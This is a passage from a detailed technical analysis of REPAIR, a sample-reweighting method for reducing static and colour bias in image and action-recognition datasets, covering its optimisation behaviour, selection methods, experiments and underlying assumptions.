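The entropy term also discourages a kind of cheating. One could reduce the mutual information between colour and digit by throwing away nearly all the eights, because the labels would then have little uncertainty left for colour to remove. In the balanced two-digit dataset, reducing the eights to 1% of the total weight, with the same mix of colours in each class, would lower the mutual information from 0.714 to 0.037 bits. The entropy of the labels would fall too, from 1 bit to 0.081, so B would be 0.46. Dividing by the entropy therefore makes this route much less rewarding, but it does not close it, because B still falls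 by about a third without any change in the link between a digit and its colour. Li and Vasconcelos say that REPAIR penalises classes that contribute nothing to the uncertainty of classification. Anyone using the method should check that no class has almost disappeared. (If only one class remained, R and H would both be zero and V would be undefined.)

### Why weights move towards 0 or 1

With a fixed estimator, the objective doesn't favour intermediate weights. Examples above the threshold keep gaining weight, and those below it keep losing weight. In *Disciplined Saddle Programming*, Schiele, Luxenberg and Boyd (2023) describe the closely related problem of fitting a model to perform as well as possible under the least favourable weights. If the weights must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a whole number k, the worst case gives a weight of 1 to the k examples with the highest losses and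 0 to the rest. Schiele et al. keep the fitted model, whereas REPAIR keeps only the weights.

*Self-Paced Learning* (2016) describes the reverse procedure, in which an example gets a weight of 1 if its loss is at most a limit λ and 0 otherwise. Training therefore uses the easy examples, and λ controls the pace. REPAIR favours the hard examples, and its limit is the average loss R rather than a value someone chooses. R rises as easy examples lose weight, so examples that were slightly harder than average may fall below it. If the estimator never changed, this would continue until almost all the weight was on the few hardest examples.

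Retraining the estimator prevents this. As bias-conflicting examples gain weight, the estimator fits them more closely, so their losses fall and those of the bias-aligned examples rise. In the two-digit dataset, the process ends when colour no longer helps predict the digit and the estimator gives each digit a probability of 0.5. Every image then has a loss of 1 bit, which equals the average, so every derivative is zero. The weights can therefore settle at intermediate values such as 1/19.

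On UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics, Li and Vasconcelos found weights ranging from 0 to 1, with a cluster near each end. The update rule may explain this pattern. If pool tables appear only in the "billiards" class, a clip with a pool table stays easy for an estimator of static features to classify, however the weights change. Its loss is below average at nearly every step, so its weight keeps falling. The sigmoid then makes it hard for a weight to move back from either end. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01, so for the same loss ω changes about 25 times more slowly at 0.01. Converting the change in ω into a change in w multiplies it by the same factor again, so the weight changes over 600 times more slowly.

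### Keeping the estimator up to date

The estimator can also fall behind the weights. Suppose that, on the two-digit dataset, it learns that red means three and green means eight, then stops learning while the weights continue to change. Nearly all the weight moves from the bias-aligned images to the green threes and red eights, the average loss approaches 4.32 bits, and V approaches −3.32, although a true bias score can't be negative. A retrained estimator would predict the digits almost perfectly from their colours under these weights, so the true B would be close to 1, which is worse than at the start. Weight would then have to move back to the red threes and green eights.

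Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, study alternating updates of this general kind. They note that when both sides learn at the same rate, the updates may cycle or diverge, except in especially well-behaved problems. They prove that if the minimising side learns slowly, the maximising side learns fast, and the function is concave in the maximising variable, the updates will reach a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement. V meets the concavity condition because the loss of logistic regression is convex in θ. The weights should therefore change slowly enough for the estimator to keep up.

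The theorem does not quite cover REPAIR, because it requires the maximising variable to stay within a bounded set and REPAIR's formula does not limit the size of θ. A stationary point may also have a higher bias than some other choice of weights. The learning rates of 10 for the weights and 10⁻³ for the estimator are not comparable, because each weight's derivative contains the factor 1/W, so they do not necessarily go against the advice. A cautious user could train the estimator almost to completion before each change in the weights. This takes little compute when the features are stored and the estimator is a single linear layer. Dehdashtian and colleagues mention the inherent instability of such two-sided optimisation when discussing adversarial feature learning, where the maximising side is usually a whole neural network and much slower to retrain.

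### Two digits and two colours, reweighted

The dataset has 475 red threes, 25 green threes, 475 green eights and 25 red eights. Suppose every bias-conflicting image has weight 1 and every bias-aligned image has weight a. The red threes then have a total weight of 475a and the green threes a total weight of 25. These are equal when a = 25/475 = 1/19. The same is true of the eights, so each of the four combinations has a total weight of 25. A red image is then equally likely to be a three or an eight, and B falls from 0.714 to 0.

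| Weight of a bias-aligned image | Share of total weight with the usual colour | Bias score B | Expected number kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.714 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 90% | 0.546 | 525 | 959 |
| 1/5 | 79% | 0.262 | 240 | 655 |
| 1/10 | 66% | 0.071 | 145 | 353 |
| 1/19 | 50% | 0.000 | 100 | 190 |
| 1/40 | 32% | 0.093 | 74 | 107 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 50 | 50 |

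Lowering a from 1 to 1/5 removes nearly two-thirds of the bias and still leaves an effective sample size (explained below) of 655. Lowering it further to 1/19 removes the rest but reduces the effective sample size to 190. Below 1/19 the bias returns, because colour starts to predict the digit in the opposite direction.

If all the weights start at 0.5 and change in very small steps, the sum of ω_j + exp(ω_j) over all images stays constant, and one can use it to calculate the final weights. The bias-aligned images end at 0.052 and the bias-conflicting ones at 0.986, which is the required ratio of 1 to 19. The weights change slowly. When γ_w is 10⁻³ times the number of images, as for the videos, the first step raises a bias-conflicting image's weight only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

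Other weights also give a B of 0. One option is to give a weight of 1 to all 50 bias-conflicting images, plus 25 of the red threes and 25 of the green eights, and a weight of 0 to the other 900 images. Only the total weight of each combination of digit and colour matters, because the estimator's only input is colour and it cannot distinguish one red three from another.

### How much data is left

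The expected number of images kept is the sum of the weights. With a weight of 1/19 for each of the 950 bias-aligned images and 1 for each of the 50 bias-conflicting images, the sum is 950/19 + 50 = 100. All the bias-conflicting images stay, and the number of bias-aligned images kept varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7.

One can also keep all 1,000 images and multiply each one's loss by its weight when training a classifier. A common measure of how much data remains in that case is the effective sample size:

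(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of examples. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses it to describe how many units a weighted regression meaningfully uses, since units with weights close to 0 hardly count. In the two-digit dataset the sum of the weights is 100 and the sum of their squares is 950/361 + 50 = 52.6, so the effective sample size is 10,000/52.6 = 190. It is larger than 100 because weighting makes some use of all 950 bias-aligned images, whereas resampling discards about 900 of them. The alternative weights of 0 and 1 give an effective sample size of only 100.

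*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the effective sample size. It does change the number of images kept. Weights of 1/38 and 1/2 would also give a B of 0 and an effective sample size of 190, but sampling with them would keep only 50 images on average.

Even an effective sample size of 190 makes the dataset look more informative than it is. Half of the total weight is on just 50 images, and the classifier has only 25 examples from which to learn what a green three looks like, whatever their weights. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* also calculates the effective sample size within groups and notes that the group figures need not add up to the overall one. Here they are 950 for the bias-aligned images and 50 for the bias-conflicting ones.

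Weighting the loss also has the practical drawback that its gradient can be much noisier than the gradient from resampling, although An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that the two are the same on average. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, giving them equal influence requires multiplying their losses by 0.53 and 10. Most training steps would contain few images from the smaller group, each with ten times its usual effect. By the paper's formula, that group contributes 0.5²/0.05 = 5 units to the average squared gradient under weighting and 0.5 under resampling.

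In one simulation by An and colleagues, the desired shares were 40% and 60%, but the available shares were 90% and 10%. Training with weights began close to the best solution but moved to a worse one within a few steps, while training with resampling stayed near the best one. The simulation had a single parameter and a loss chosen to simplify the analysis, but resampling also did better than weighting in their classification and regression experiments.

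However, their method draws new examples at every training step, so it can eventually use all the data, whereas REPAIR draws once and discards the rest before training begins. For training a classifier, it would make sense to draw every mini-batch with probabilities proportional to the REPAIR weights, which would avoid the noise and most of the waste. Publishing a less biased dataset still requires a fixed selection.

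### Five ways to build the new dataset

Li and Vasconcelos compare four ways of using the weights, plus a control that ignores them. The last two columns show what each would do to the two-digit dataset with weights of 1/19 and 1, assuming the rankings break ties at random.

| Method | Which examples it keeps | Images kept | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Those with a weight of at least 0.5 | 50 | 1 |
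| Ranking | The 50% with the largest weights | 500 | About 0.53 |
| Per-class ranking | The 50% of each class with the largest weights | 500 | About 0.53 |
| Sampling | Each one with probability w_i | About 100 | About 0 |
| Uniform control | A random 50% | 500 | About 0.71 |

Only sampling reproduces the weighted dataset for which REPAIR minimised the bias. Thresholding keeps only green threes and red eights, so colour predicts the digit perfectly and a classifier trained on the result would learn the shortcut with the colours swapped. Ranking keeps all 50 bias-conflicting images, but the other 450 images it keeps are bias-aligned.

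Thresholding does unusually badly in this example because the images are of only two kinds and REPAIR gives them very different weights. Li and Vasconcelos drew the colour of each digit from a range of shades, so some bias-aligned images were harder to predict than others. In their tests, thresholding and ranking reduced strong colour biases more than sampling did.

The result of ranking depends heavily on the percentage kept. If it kept the top 10% of the two-digit dataset instead of the top 50%, the 100 images would include about 50 of each kind and B would be close to 0. For the videos, Li and Vasconcelos ranked the clips and tried keeping 75%, 50% and 25%. An advantage of ranking is that the size of the new dataset is known in advance. With thresholding and sampling, the size depends on the absolute weights, which the objective does not determine. For example, multiplying every weight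 by 0.4 would leave V unchanged, but no example would pass a threshold of 0.5.

Per-class ranking keeps the same share of every class, so it cannot remove a class whose examples all have low weights. This helps protect against the loophole in the entropy term. But it must also keep half of the clips in a class like "billiards", even if every one of them can be recognised from the pool table alone.

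The uniform control, a random half of the dataset, is included because a smaller dataset may give different results for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, a classifier trained on half the data will usually be less accurate. Comparing the four weighted selections with the random half separates the effect of which examples were removed from the effect of how many were removed.

### Reweighting the training and test data together

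Li and Vasconcelos run REPAIR on the training and test data combined, so that both have the same distribution afterwards. If they reweighted only the training data, a classifier might stop using colour but still be tested on data in which colour matched the digit 95% of the time. The classifier could then score lower than before even if it had become better at recognising shapes.

Reweighting both the training and test sets makes scores from before and after incomparable, because the test has changed. Suppose one classifier uses only colour, and another uses only shape and is right 90% of the time, whatever the colour. They score 95% and 90% on the original two-digit test images, but 50% and 90% on a reweighted test set with a B of 0. The new ranking reflects the task better, so it is useful for comparing models. But it does not show that training on the reweighted data made the first classifier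 worse or the second one better, since neither classifier has changed.

A classifier that relies on φ will almost certainly score lower on the new test set, because REPAIR selects test examples partly on the basis that they were difficult for a linear classifier using φ. The new test set is also smaller, and with a quarter of the clips the margin of error is twice as large.

Sharing the bias estimator also leaks some test information into training, because the labels of the test examples influence θ, and θ influences which training examples are kept. The effect is probably small, since the final classifier never trains on a test example, but the test data are no longer independent of the choices made in training. Testing whether REPAIR produces better classifiers requires test data that were not used in the weighting and do not contain the shortcut, such as the original grey digits.

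## What the weighting experiments found

### Coloured digits

Li and Vasconcelos first tested REPAIR on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Because they added the colours themselves, they could set the strength of the shortcut and still had the grey originals for a test without it. For each image of digit y, they drew a colour z = (r, g, b) at random from a normal distribution:

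z ~ N(μ_y, σ²I)

Here μ_y is the average colour of that digit, and σ controls how much the colour varies from one image to the next. When σ is large, some threes have a colour more typical of eights. Suppose each colour channel runs from 0 to 1 and the average colours of two equally common digits are 0.4 apart. The best guess of the digit from its colour is then right 97.7% of the time for σ = 0.1, 84.1% for σ = 0.2 and 69.1% for σ = 0.4.

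The linear bias estimator happens to be exactly right for such data. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of digit y given colour z is

μ_y · z / σ² − |μ_y|² / (2σ²) + log p(y)

plus a term that is the same for every digit and cancels in the softmax. This is a weighted sum of r, g and b plus a constant, which is what a linear layer computes. The bias score can therefore equal the true I(Z;Y)/H(Y) here, unlike in the XOR example with ink and paper.

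As σ shrank and the bias rose, LeNet-5, the small network Li and Vasconcelos used, stayed accurate on coloured digits, but its accuracy on grey ones fell close to the 10% expected from guessing. Part of the fall may have another cause, because a smaller σ also makes the training colours less varied, so a grey digit looks less like anything the network has seen. Testing on randomly coloured digits, as Nam and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

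The next experiment compared the four ways of using REPAIR's weights with keeping a random half of the images. It used several values of σ, and the results were averaged over five runs. All four reduced the colour bias far more than random removal did, and networks trained on the selected images recognised more of the grey digits. When the bias was strong, sampling did less well than thresholding and ranking, probably because nearly all the images then have their usual colour, and even a small chance of keeping each one lets many through.

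This is strong evidence that removing a shortcut from the training data can make a network rely more on the intended cue. The random half shows that the improvement does not come from using fewer images, although only the two ranking rules keep exactly as many images as the random half. The weights also depend only on colour, which Li and Vasconcelos assigned without regard to the handwriting. REPAIR therefore changed the link between colour and digit, and could not have favoured neat or untidy digits. Such side effects are harder to rule out in real videos.

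### Static bias in action videos

For action recognition, Li and Vasconcelos used ResNet-50 features as the static representation and ran REPAIR on UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics. The clips with the lowest weights had obvious static cues, such as the pool table in "billiards" or the parallel vertical lines in "playing harp". Clips with high weights, such as complicated interactions between people in "push", had no such cues. Kinetics had a larger share of clips with weights above 0.5 than the other two datasets, which left more freedom in choosing which clips to keep.

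They then ranked the clips by weight, kept the top 75%, 50% or 25%, and trained new bias estimators on what was left. The static bias fell considerably in all three datasets, whereas removing the same number of clips at random hardly changed it. So the weights reduce the bias as intended, even when it is measured with a retrained estimator.

However, the same ImageNet features were used both to choose the clips and to measure the result, so the lower score does not measure how well other static features still predict the actions. Li and colleagues had already used separate networks for objects, scenes and people in RESOUND. Measuring the reduced datasets with the scene and people networks would have been a good check.

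### The static bias dependency coefficient

Li and Vasconcelos next asked how much different networks depend on static cues. They trained and tested three of them on the original datasets and on the reduced ones:

- **C2D** applies an ordinary image network, ResNet-50, to each frame separately and averages the predictions. It cannot use the order of the frames.
- **TSN**, the temporal segment network, combines predictions from several short snippets of a video. In this experiment its input was the difference between successive frames.
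- **I3D** uses filters that span several frames as well as an area of the picture, so it can respond to movement directly.

All three were less accurate on the clips that REPAIR selected. To separate this from the effect of having less data, Li and Vasconcelos compared each result with the same network's accuracy on a random selection of the same size. Their static bias dependency coefficient, β, is the average difference at the three sizes:

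β = average over p of [ A_random(p) − A_REPAIR(p) ], for p = 75%, 50% and 25%

A_random(p) and A_REPAIR(p) are the accuracies when a proportion p of the clips remains. A β of 0.2 means that the network's accuracy falls 20 percentage points more on REPAIR's selection than on a random one.

| Network | β on UCF101 | β on HMDB51 | β on Kinetics | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.198 |
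| TSN | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| I3D | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.116 |

Li and Vasconcelos conclude that C2D depends much more on static bias than TSN and I3D do, and take this as a sign that efforts to build better video networks are succeeding. The gap is large on UCF101 and HMDB51. But on Kinetics, by far the largest of the three datasets, C2D and TSN have the same coefficient and I3D's is less than two points lower.

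C2D also provides a reference point for β, because it can use only static cues. Its β on Kinetics is only 0.146, so I3D's 0.128 there may indicate a lot of dependence on static cues, even though it looks small. I3D's β is 31% of C2D's on UCF101, 66% on HMDB51 and 88% on Kinetics.

A different kind of measurement agrees better with the Kinetics column than with the averages. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) examined individual units inside networks trained on Kinetics. They showed each network pairs of videos with the same frames in a different order, and pairs with the same movement but different colours and textures. A unit counts as static if its responses correlate strongly only across the first kind of pair, and as dynamic if they do so only across the second. Most of the networks with three-dimensional filters, including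 I3D, had about the same percentage of dynamic units as C2D. The method doesn't measure how much each unit matters to the final prediction, and changing the colours leaves the outlines of objects in place, but the result is still a reason to doubt that I3D had largely avoided the problem.

The reduced datasets also changed the ranking of C2D and TSN, with C2D more accurate on the full UCF101 and TSN more accurate when 50% or 25% of the clips were left. Going by the coefficients, REPAIR's selection lowered accuracy by an average of 21.3 points for C2D and 11.5 for TSN, enough to erase any C2D lead smaller than about 10 points. Li and Vasconcelos argue that a ranking on the original data may partly reflect how well each network exploits static cues, and that a better temporal model can rank below a weaker static one. That warning seems right, but it is harder to say whether TSN is the better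 model of human action, because REPAIR's selection may have been unfair to C2D.

### Fewer static cues or harder clips?

REPAIR selects clips that are difficult for a static classifier. Some are difficult because their backgrounds don't indicate the class, but others may be dark, blurred, badly framed or mislabelled, which would make them difficult for any classifier.

An invented example shows that this matters. Suppose half of 1,000 clips are sharp and half are blurred. A static classifier identifies 80% of the sharp clips and 40% of the blurred ones. A motion-only classifier identifies 90% and 60%, or 75% of all the clips, and within each group its mistakes are unrelated to the static classifier's. The static classifier gets 400 clips wrong, of which 100 are sharp and 300 are blurred. On those 400, the motion classifier is right 67.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points lower than on all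 the clips, even though it uses no static cues. I3D's coefficient on UCF101 amounts to 6.5 points, so harder clips alone could account for a loss of that size.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with text. They used AFLite, the filtering method of Le Bras and colleagues, to remove easy examples from the test sets of four language tasks, and repeated this with features from 18 language models. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. After filtering with the features of one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also depended a good deal on which model had supplied the features.

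Two of their other results bear directly on β. Human annotators had agreed less often on the examples the filter kept, so some of the difficulty came from ambiguous or wrong labels. A model also usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter used features from the same pretrained model. C2D was in a similar position in the REPAIR experiments, because it is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and REPAIR had chosen the clips on which a linear classifier with ImageNet ResNet-50 features did badly. TSN and I3D differ more from the filter in their input or design, so some of C2D's extra loss may come from sharing the filter's weaknesses.

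I3D was the only one of the three models pretrained on Kinetics as well as ImageNet. Kinetics and UCF101 both draw their clips from YouTube and share many actions, so the pretraining may have helped I3D with difficult UCF101 clips. That would lower its β on UCF101 whether or not it used fewer static cues.

Differences in class size add to the uncertainty. Li and Vasconcelos ranked all the clips together, so a class like "billiards" could lose most of its clips while "push" kept nearly all of them. The random selections were the same size overall but would have kept roughly the original mix of classes. The researchers also changed the training and test clips together, so β does not separate what a network learned from how hard its test was. Testing every trained network on both selections would have helped to separate the two.

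Changing the static cue while leaving the action alone is more informative. Li (2023), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, replaced the backgrounds of HMDB51 test clips with artificial stripes. The accuracy of Swin-T, a more recent video network, fell from 73.9% to 41.4%. The people and their movements were still there, so the actions themselves had not become harder, but the unfamiliar backgrounds may have caused some of the errors.

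*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* gives more detailed results for TimeSformer, another recent network, on UCF101. Its ordinary accuracy was 91.8%. It still classified about 64% of the clips correctly when the people were removed and the gaps filled in, but only about 27% when the people were left in and the background was blanked out. When the background came from a clip of a different action, accuracy was 19.6%, and about a third of the mistakes named the action that belonged to the background. Errors unrelated to the background would seldom fall on that one class out of 101, so this pattern is much better evidence of reliance on static cues than a drop in accuracy.

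*TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy and also tests whether a model relies on static features. The method finds static features that recur in a dataset, such as trees, and compares the model's accuracy on clips of the same action with and without them. A difference alone could just mean that clips with trees are harder, so the method also takes frames from the misclassified clips, repeats each one to make a motionless video, and checks how confident the model is in the same wrong answer. One recent model, VideoCLIP-XL, tended to misclassify "swinging on something" when trees were in view, because it associated trees with "climbing tree".

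The inventors of β later proposed another measure themselves. Li and Vasconcelos, in *Improving Video Model Transfer with Dynamic Representation Learning*, train a second network, which sees each frame separately, to imitate the predictions of a video network. The remaining disagreement between the two is the video network's dynamic score. For a video network f and frame-by-frame networks g, it is

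γ(f) = min over g of E[ KL( f(x) ‖ g(x) ) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A network like C2D scores 0. Both networks see the same clips, and the correct labels play no part, so a selection of harder clips no longer distorts the comparison in the way it can with β.

A low dynamic score is still ambiguous. If single frames are enough to predict the labels, a frame-by-frame network can reproduce the outputs of even a perfect classifier, which will then have a low score however it reached its answers. For example, among four ordinarily trained networks, the dynamic score fell from 0.81 for the least accurate on Kinetics (56.4%) to 0.45 for the most accurate (71.2%). The more accurate networks may have relied more on static cues, or their predictions may simply have been closer to the correct labels.

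### Transfer from Kinetics to HMDB51

A test on another dataset avoids some of these problems, because the test clips stay the same when the training data changes. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on the 12 actions that Kinetics and HMDB51 share, using either all the Kinetics clips or the subsets chosen by REPAIR, and tested it on HMDB51 without further training. They preferred HMDB51 to UCF101 because many of its clips come from films, so it was less likely to have the same shortcuts as Kinetics.

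| Share of Kinetics clips kept | Mean average precision on HMDB51 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.48 | |
| 75% | 63.45 | +1.97 |
| 50% | 63.06 | +1.58 |
| 25% | 63.24 | +1.76 |

A network trained on a quarter of the clips did no worse than one trained on all of them, which is impressive. But the experiment is too small to validate REPAIR, although Li and Vasconcelos regard the improvement of about two points as doing so. They report no error bars, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if they retrained the same network. All three improvements are measured against a single score of 61.48, and if that run happened to be a point too low, every subset would look a point better than it should.

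They also did not report results for random subsets of Kinetics in this test, although they used random subsets in the others. Random removal would probably lower the score, in which case REPAIR's true benefit would be larger than two points. But without the comparison, we can't rule out that the smaller training set itself raised the score, for instance by giving the network less opportunity to overfit to Kinetics.

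The scores also do not rise steadily as the bias falls. Removing the first quarter of the clips brought the whole improvement, and removing another half made no clear difference. The benefit of less bias and the harm of less data may plausibly have cancelled out, but the four scores would look the same if the bias had little to do with the improvement.

The results for single actions are weaker still. For each of the 12 actions, Li and Vasconcelos plotted average precision against the static bias of the training set and fitted a line through the four points. The slope was negative for seven actions, so less bias went with better transfer in those cases. If each slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, seven or more would be negative about 39% of the time.

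They point out that the relation was strongly negative for the actions that transferred worst, "hug", "somersault" and "sword", and positive for those that transferred well. They attribute this to static cues, which are the same in both datasets for some actions, so that relying on them helps, and different for others. This fits the idea of representation bias well, but some of the pattern could appear without any difference in cues, because actions with very high scores have little room to improve and those with very low scores have little room to get worse.

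The later work on dynamic scores supports the general idea better. In it, Li and Vasconcelos trained four networks on Kinetics with a penalty for being easy to imitate frame by frame. The networks' accuracy on Kinetics fell by 2 to 3 points, while linear classifiers trained on their features gained between 2.3 and 4.1 points on HMDB51. All four networks improved on HMDB51, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the method used no sample weights.

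### Playing the videos backwards

Li and Vasconcelos also wanted to know whether I3D pays more attention to the order of events after training on less biased data. They took clips of 64 frames, ran each one forwards and backwards through the network, and measured the distance between the two feature vectors:

T = average over clips of ‖ φ(x) − φ(x reversed) ‖

Here φ is the feature extractor of the trained I3D, and T is the temporal structure score. The test clips came from Something-Something V2, a dataset where many actions, such as opening and closing, differ mainly in the direction of time.

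The score should start at zero because I3D's filters begin as copies of an image network's filters, repeated along the time dimension. Each filter gives the same weight to every frame it covers, so reversing the video only reverses the order of the outputs, and averaging them over the clip gives the same features in either direction. Any later difference must come from training on videos.

| Share of clips kept | UCF101, REPAIR | UCF101, random | HMDB51, REPAIR | HMDB51, random | Kinetics, REPAIR | Kinetics, random |
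|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.76 | | 2.04 | | 3.67 | |
| 75% | 1.76 | 1.75 ± 0.03 | 2.03 | 2.02 ± 0.02 | 3.63 | 3.66 ± 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1.79 ± 0.04 | 2.25 | 2.07 ± 0.07 | 3.68 | 3.56 ± 0.04 |
| 25% | 1.96 | 1.78 ± 0.05 | 2.31 | 2.08 ± 0.02 | 3.83 | 3.59 ± 0.03 |

This experiment is better than the transfer test because it has a random control with error bars and covers three training sets. Keeping 75% of the clips made no difference on any of them. At 25%, the score was 10% higher with REPAIR than with random selection on UCF101, 11% higher on HMDB51 and 7% higher on Kinetics. These differences are several times the reported spread of the random results. The REPAIR scores have no error bars, but the agreement between the three datasets suggests the effect is real.

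The much higher scores for Kinetics don't show that training on Kinetics teaches a network more about time, because the distance depends on the size of the features. If a network doubled all its features and halved the weights of its last layer, its predictions would stay the same but T would double. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) use a similar distance in *Before It Fades* but divide it by the size of the forward video's features. In three language models that answer questions about videos, they found that this distance was largest in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank towards the output. Such models often give the same answer when a clip runs backwards, so a difference between features doesn't necessarily affect the prediction.

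The features may also change for reasons unrelated to understanding the action. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) reversed clips from Something-Something V2 and measured what fraction of the changed predictions were the opposite action, as when "pushing" becomes "pulling". They multiplied this fraction by a distance between the features that ignores their size. Of the four networks they compared, VideoPrism changed its predictions most often but had the smallest fraction of changes to the opposite action. Li and Vasconcelos's score cannot distinguish a network like this from one that recognises the reversed action. It can also miss real knowledge of movement, because a network that recognises clapping from the speed of the hands might have the same features whether the clip plays forwards or backwards.

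The predictions are difficult to check because reversed videos are harder to recognise. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), six of seven video models wrongly chose the answer that fits the clip running forwards about twice as often as they would have if their errors on reversed clips were random. One such mistake was to answer "being constructed" for a construction video played backwards, which looked like a demolition. A model may therefore fail a reversal test because it has learned which way events usually go, which is a kind of knowledge about time.

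## The assumptions behind sample weighting

The reasoning behind REPAIR depends on five premises. Li and Vasconcelos do not list them, but the method needs them all:

1. The representation φ captures the unwanted cue and little of what the task requires.
2. The dataset contains bias-conflicting examples.
3. Examples with a high loss are informative, and few of them are mislabelled or ambiguous.
4. The network that trains on the weighted data responds to the weights.
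5. Removing the one bias that φ measures makes the network better at the task.

Most of these assumptions can be false even when the bias score falls to zero, so a low score does not show that the method has worked.

### Whether φ captures only the unwanted cue

For the coloured digits, the first premise holds almost exactly, because φ is the colour of the ink and has nothing to do with the handwriting.

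For the videos, φ is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its features respond to scenery, but also to people, their posture and the objects they hold. A still frame of somebody upside down with both hands on the floor is good evidence of a handstand, and few people would call that a shortcut. REPAIR treats this posture the same way as scenery such as a pool table, because the bias score cannot distinguish a legitimate cue from a shortcut.

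The dataset of red and green digits shows the harm this can do. Suppose φ contains the colour and a rough reading of the digit's shape, which is right for 90% of the images whatever their colour. The last two columns give the total weight of each kind of image once B has reached 0.

| Kind of image | Number | Weight if φ is colour only | Weight if φ is colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, shape read correctly | 855 | 45 | 5 |
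| Usual colour, shape misread | 95 | 5 | 45 |
| Unusual colour, shape read correctly | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Unusual colour, shape misread | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When colour is the only feature measured, 90% of the remaining weight is on images whose shape is easy to read, as in the original dataset. When shape is measured too, the share is 50%, because B can reach 0 only if neither feature helps to predict the digit, so half of the weight has to be on images that look like the wrong digit. B is 0 in both cases, but the second dataset is much worse for learning to read digits.

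Le Bras and colleagues ran their filtering method, AFLite, under conditions close to the second case. Their ImageNet features came from a network they had trained on the task itself, using a fifth of the data. They then trained a network on the 40% of ImageNet that the filter kept and tested it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are unusually difficult for image classifiers. It scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Hard examples can therefore be more useful than random ones even when φ contains a lot of real signal, but the gain was small compared with the loss from discarding data.

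Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove genuinely easy examples along with the biased ones. For example, it removed the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles" from SNLI. The second sentence plainly follows from the first, and a model ought to learn such inferences.

The obvious remedy is a narrower φ. For actions, one could extract the features from frames with the people painted over, as in Weinzaepfel and Rogez's experiment, so that φ would contain the scenery and little about posture. But a narrower φ also misses more of the shortcuts.

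### Whether the data contain bias-conflicting examples

Weights change the proportions of the examples in a dataset but cannot add kinds of examples that are missing. If the cue determines the label on every example, no choice of weights lowers the bias.

To prove this, suppose there is a function g such that y_i = g(z_i) for every example i, and take any weights that leave at least two classes in the dataset. Examples with the same features always have the same label, so no uncertainty about the label remains once the features are known. Under the new weights H(Y|Z) is therefore 0, which gives

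I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − 0 = H(Y)

B = I(Z;Y) / H(Y) = 1

The division is valid because H(Y) is positive whenever two classes have positive weight.

The linear bias estimator gives the same result if a linear layer can represent the rule. Suppose that some setting θ gives the correct class a score at least m higher than any other class, for every example. Multiplying θ by a number c then makes the loss on each example at most

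log( 1 + (K − 1) exp(−cm) )

where K is the number of classes. This bound approaches 0 as c grows, and so does any weighted average of the losses. R* is therefore 0 and B is 1 for all weights. If a linear layer cannot represent the rule, the score may be low, as with the coloured ink on light and dark paper.

In UCF101, REPAIR can favour "playing piano" clips in which the piano is hard to see, or reduce the whole class, but it cannot produce a clip of somebody dusting a piano. Nam and colleagues state openly that their own training method needs bias-conflicting examples too, and they believe that real datasets contain them. Many do, but there may be very few. Nam and colleagues also tried REPAIR on their coloured digits, and measured its accuracy on images without the correlation:

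| Training images with the usual colour | Bias-conflicting images per 1,000 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 77.6% | 82.5% |
| 98% | 20 | 62.3% | 72.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 50.3% | 67.3% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 35.3% | 56.4% |

As the shortcut gets stronger, REPAIR's advantage over ordinary training grows from 5 to 21 points, but its own accuracy falls by 26 points. The weights can give the few images in unusual colours more influence on training, but those images show only a few of the ways to write a digit.

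When bias-conflicting examples are missing or too rare, new data is needed. *DDB* (2025) creates extra images with a diffusion model. One of its datasets is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. The class without blond hair includes many bald people and people in hats, and the images generated from their portraits were corrupted and had to be discarded.

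Adding real data from another source can introduce a new shortcut. If a disease is more common at one of two hospitals, a classifier trained on records from both can predict the disease from signs of which hospital a record came from. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that making the disease equally common in both sets of records often, but not always, helped the group with the lowest accuracy. One reason is that balancing discards data. Balancing helped more consistently in a comparison that kept the dataset size fixed.

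### Whether the hard examples are informative

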